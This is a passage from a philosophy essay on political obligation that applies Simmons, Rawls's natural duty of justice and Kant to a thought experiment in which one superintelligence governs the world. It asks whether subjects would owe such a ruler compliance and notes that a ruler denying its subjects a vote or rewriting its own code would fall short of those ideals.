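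Even that right would have limits. Simmons holds that states may demand from unwilling inhabitants only what one person could demand from another if there were no states. Anyone may stop a man about to cut through the embankment, so the ruler may too. To fine a man for missing work on the embankment, the ruler would also need to argue that his neighbours could insist he do his share and that it could collect from him on their behalf, but it would have no such argument for fining someone for whistling.

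### The natural duty of justice

The natural duty of justice, which Rawls turned to in 1971, requires people to support and comply with just institutions that apply to them. It also requires them to help establish such institutions where they are missing, at least if the burden on them is not too great.

Immanuel Kant argued for something similar in the eighteenth century. He held that people who cannot avoid living side by side cannot have secure rights without common laws, so each must accept such laws. Simmons replies that someone who respects everyone else's rights but declines to join their state is hardly a threat to them, and is less dangerous than a dishonest member. But even honest neighbours can disagree about where one farm ends and the next begins. If each enforced their own opinion, nobody's land would be secure, so they have good reason to accept a common judge. Kant's argument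 is convincing at least for disputes like these.

The natural duty still has trouble with particularity, since just states abroad have the same claim to support. Simmons thinks that living within a state's borders does not solve this, because a state may be mostly just and still largely ignore some of the people who live there. If one superintelligence governed the whole world, there would be no foreign institutions with an equal claim to support. But Simmons would say that political obligation should not depend on whether another just state happens to exist.

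The natural duty of justice does not depend directly on who rules. A superintelligence could settle a boundary dispute between households without sharing their burdens or belonging to their community. If justice consists only of security, respect for rights and fair shares, the superintelligence's subjects could have the same duty to comply as they would under human judges.

The duty may still depend on how the ruler came to power and how it makes laws. Rawls's requirement of equal liberties would count against a superintelligence whose subjects had no vote, as it would against a human autocrat. Kant's ideal was a republic in which "law itself rules and depends on no particular person", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A machine that applied a fixed code impartially might come closer to this than human officials do, but not if it could rewrite the code at any time.

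If justice does require a vote, the natural duty gives the households a reason to press for one. It doesn't follow that they should let the embankment decay in the meantime, since the people behind it would still need protection.
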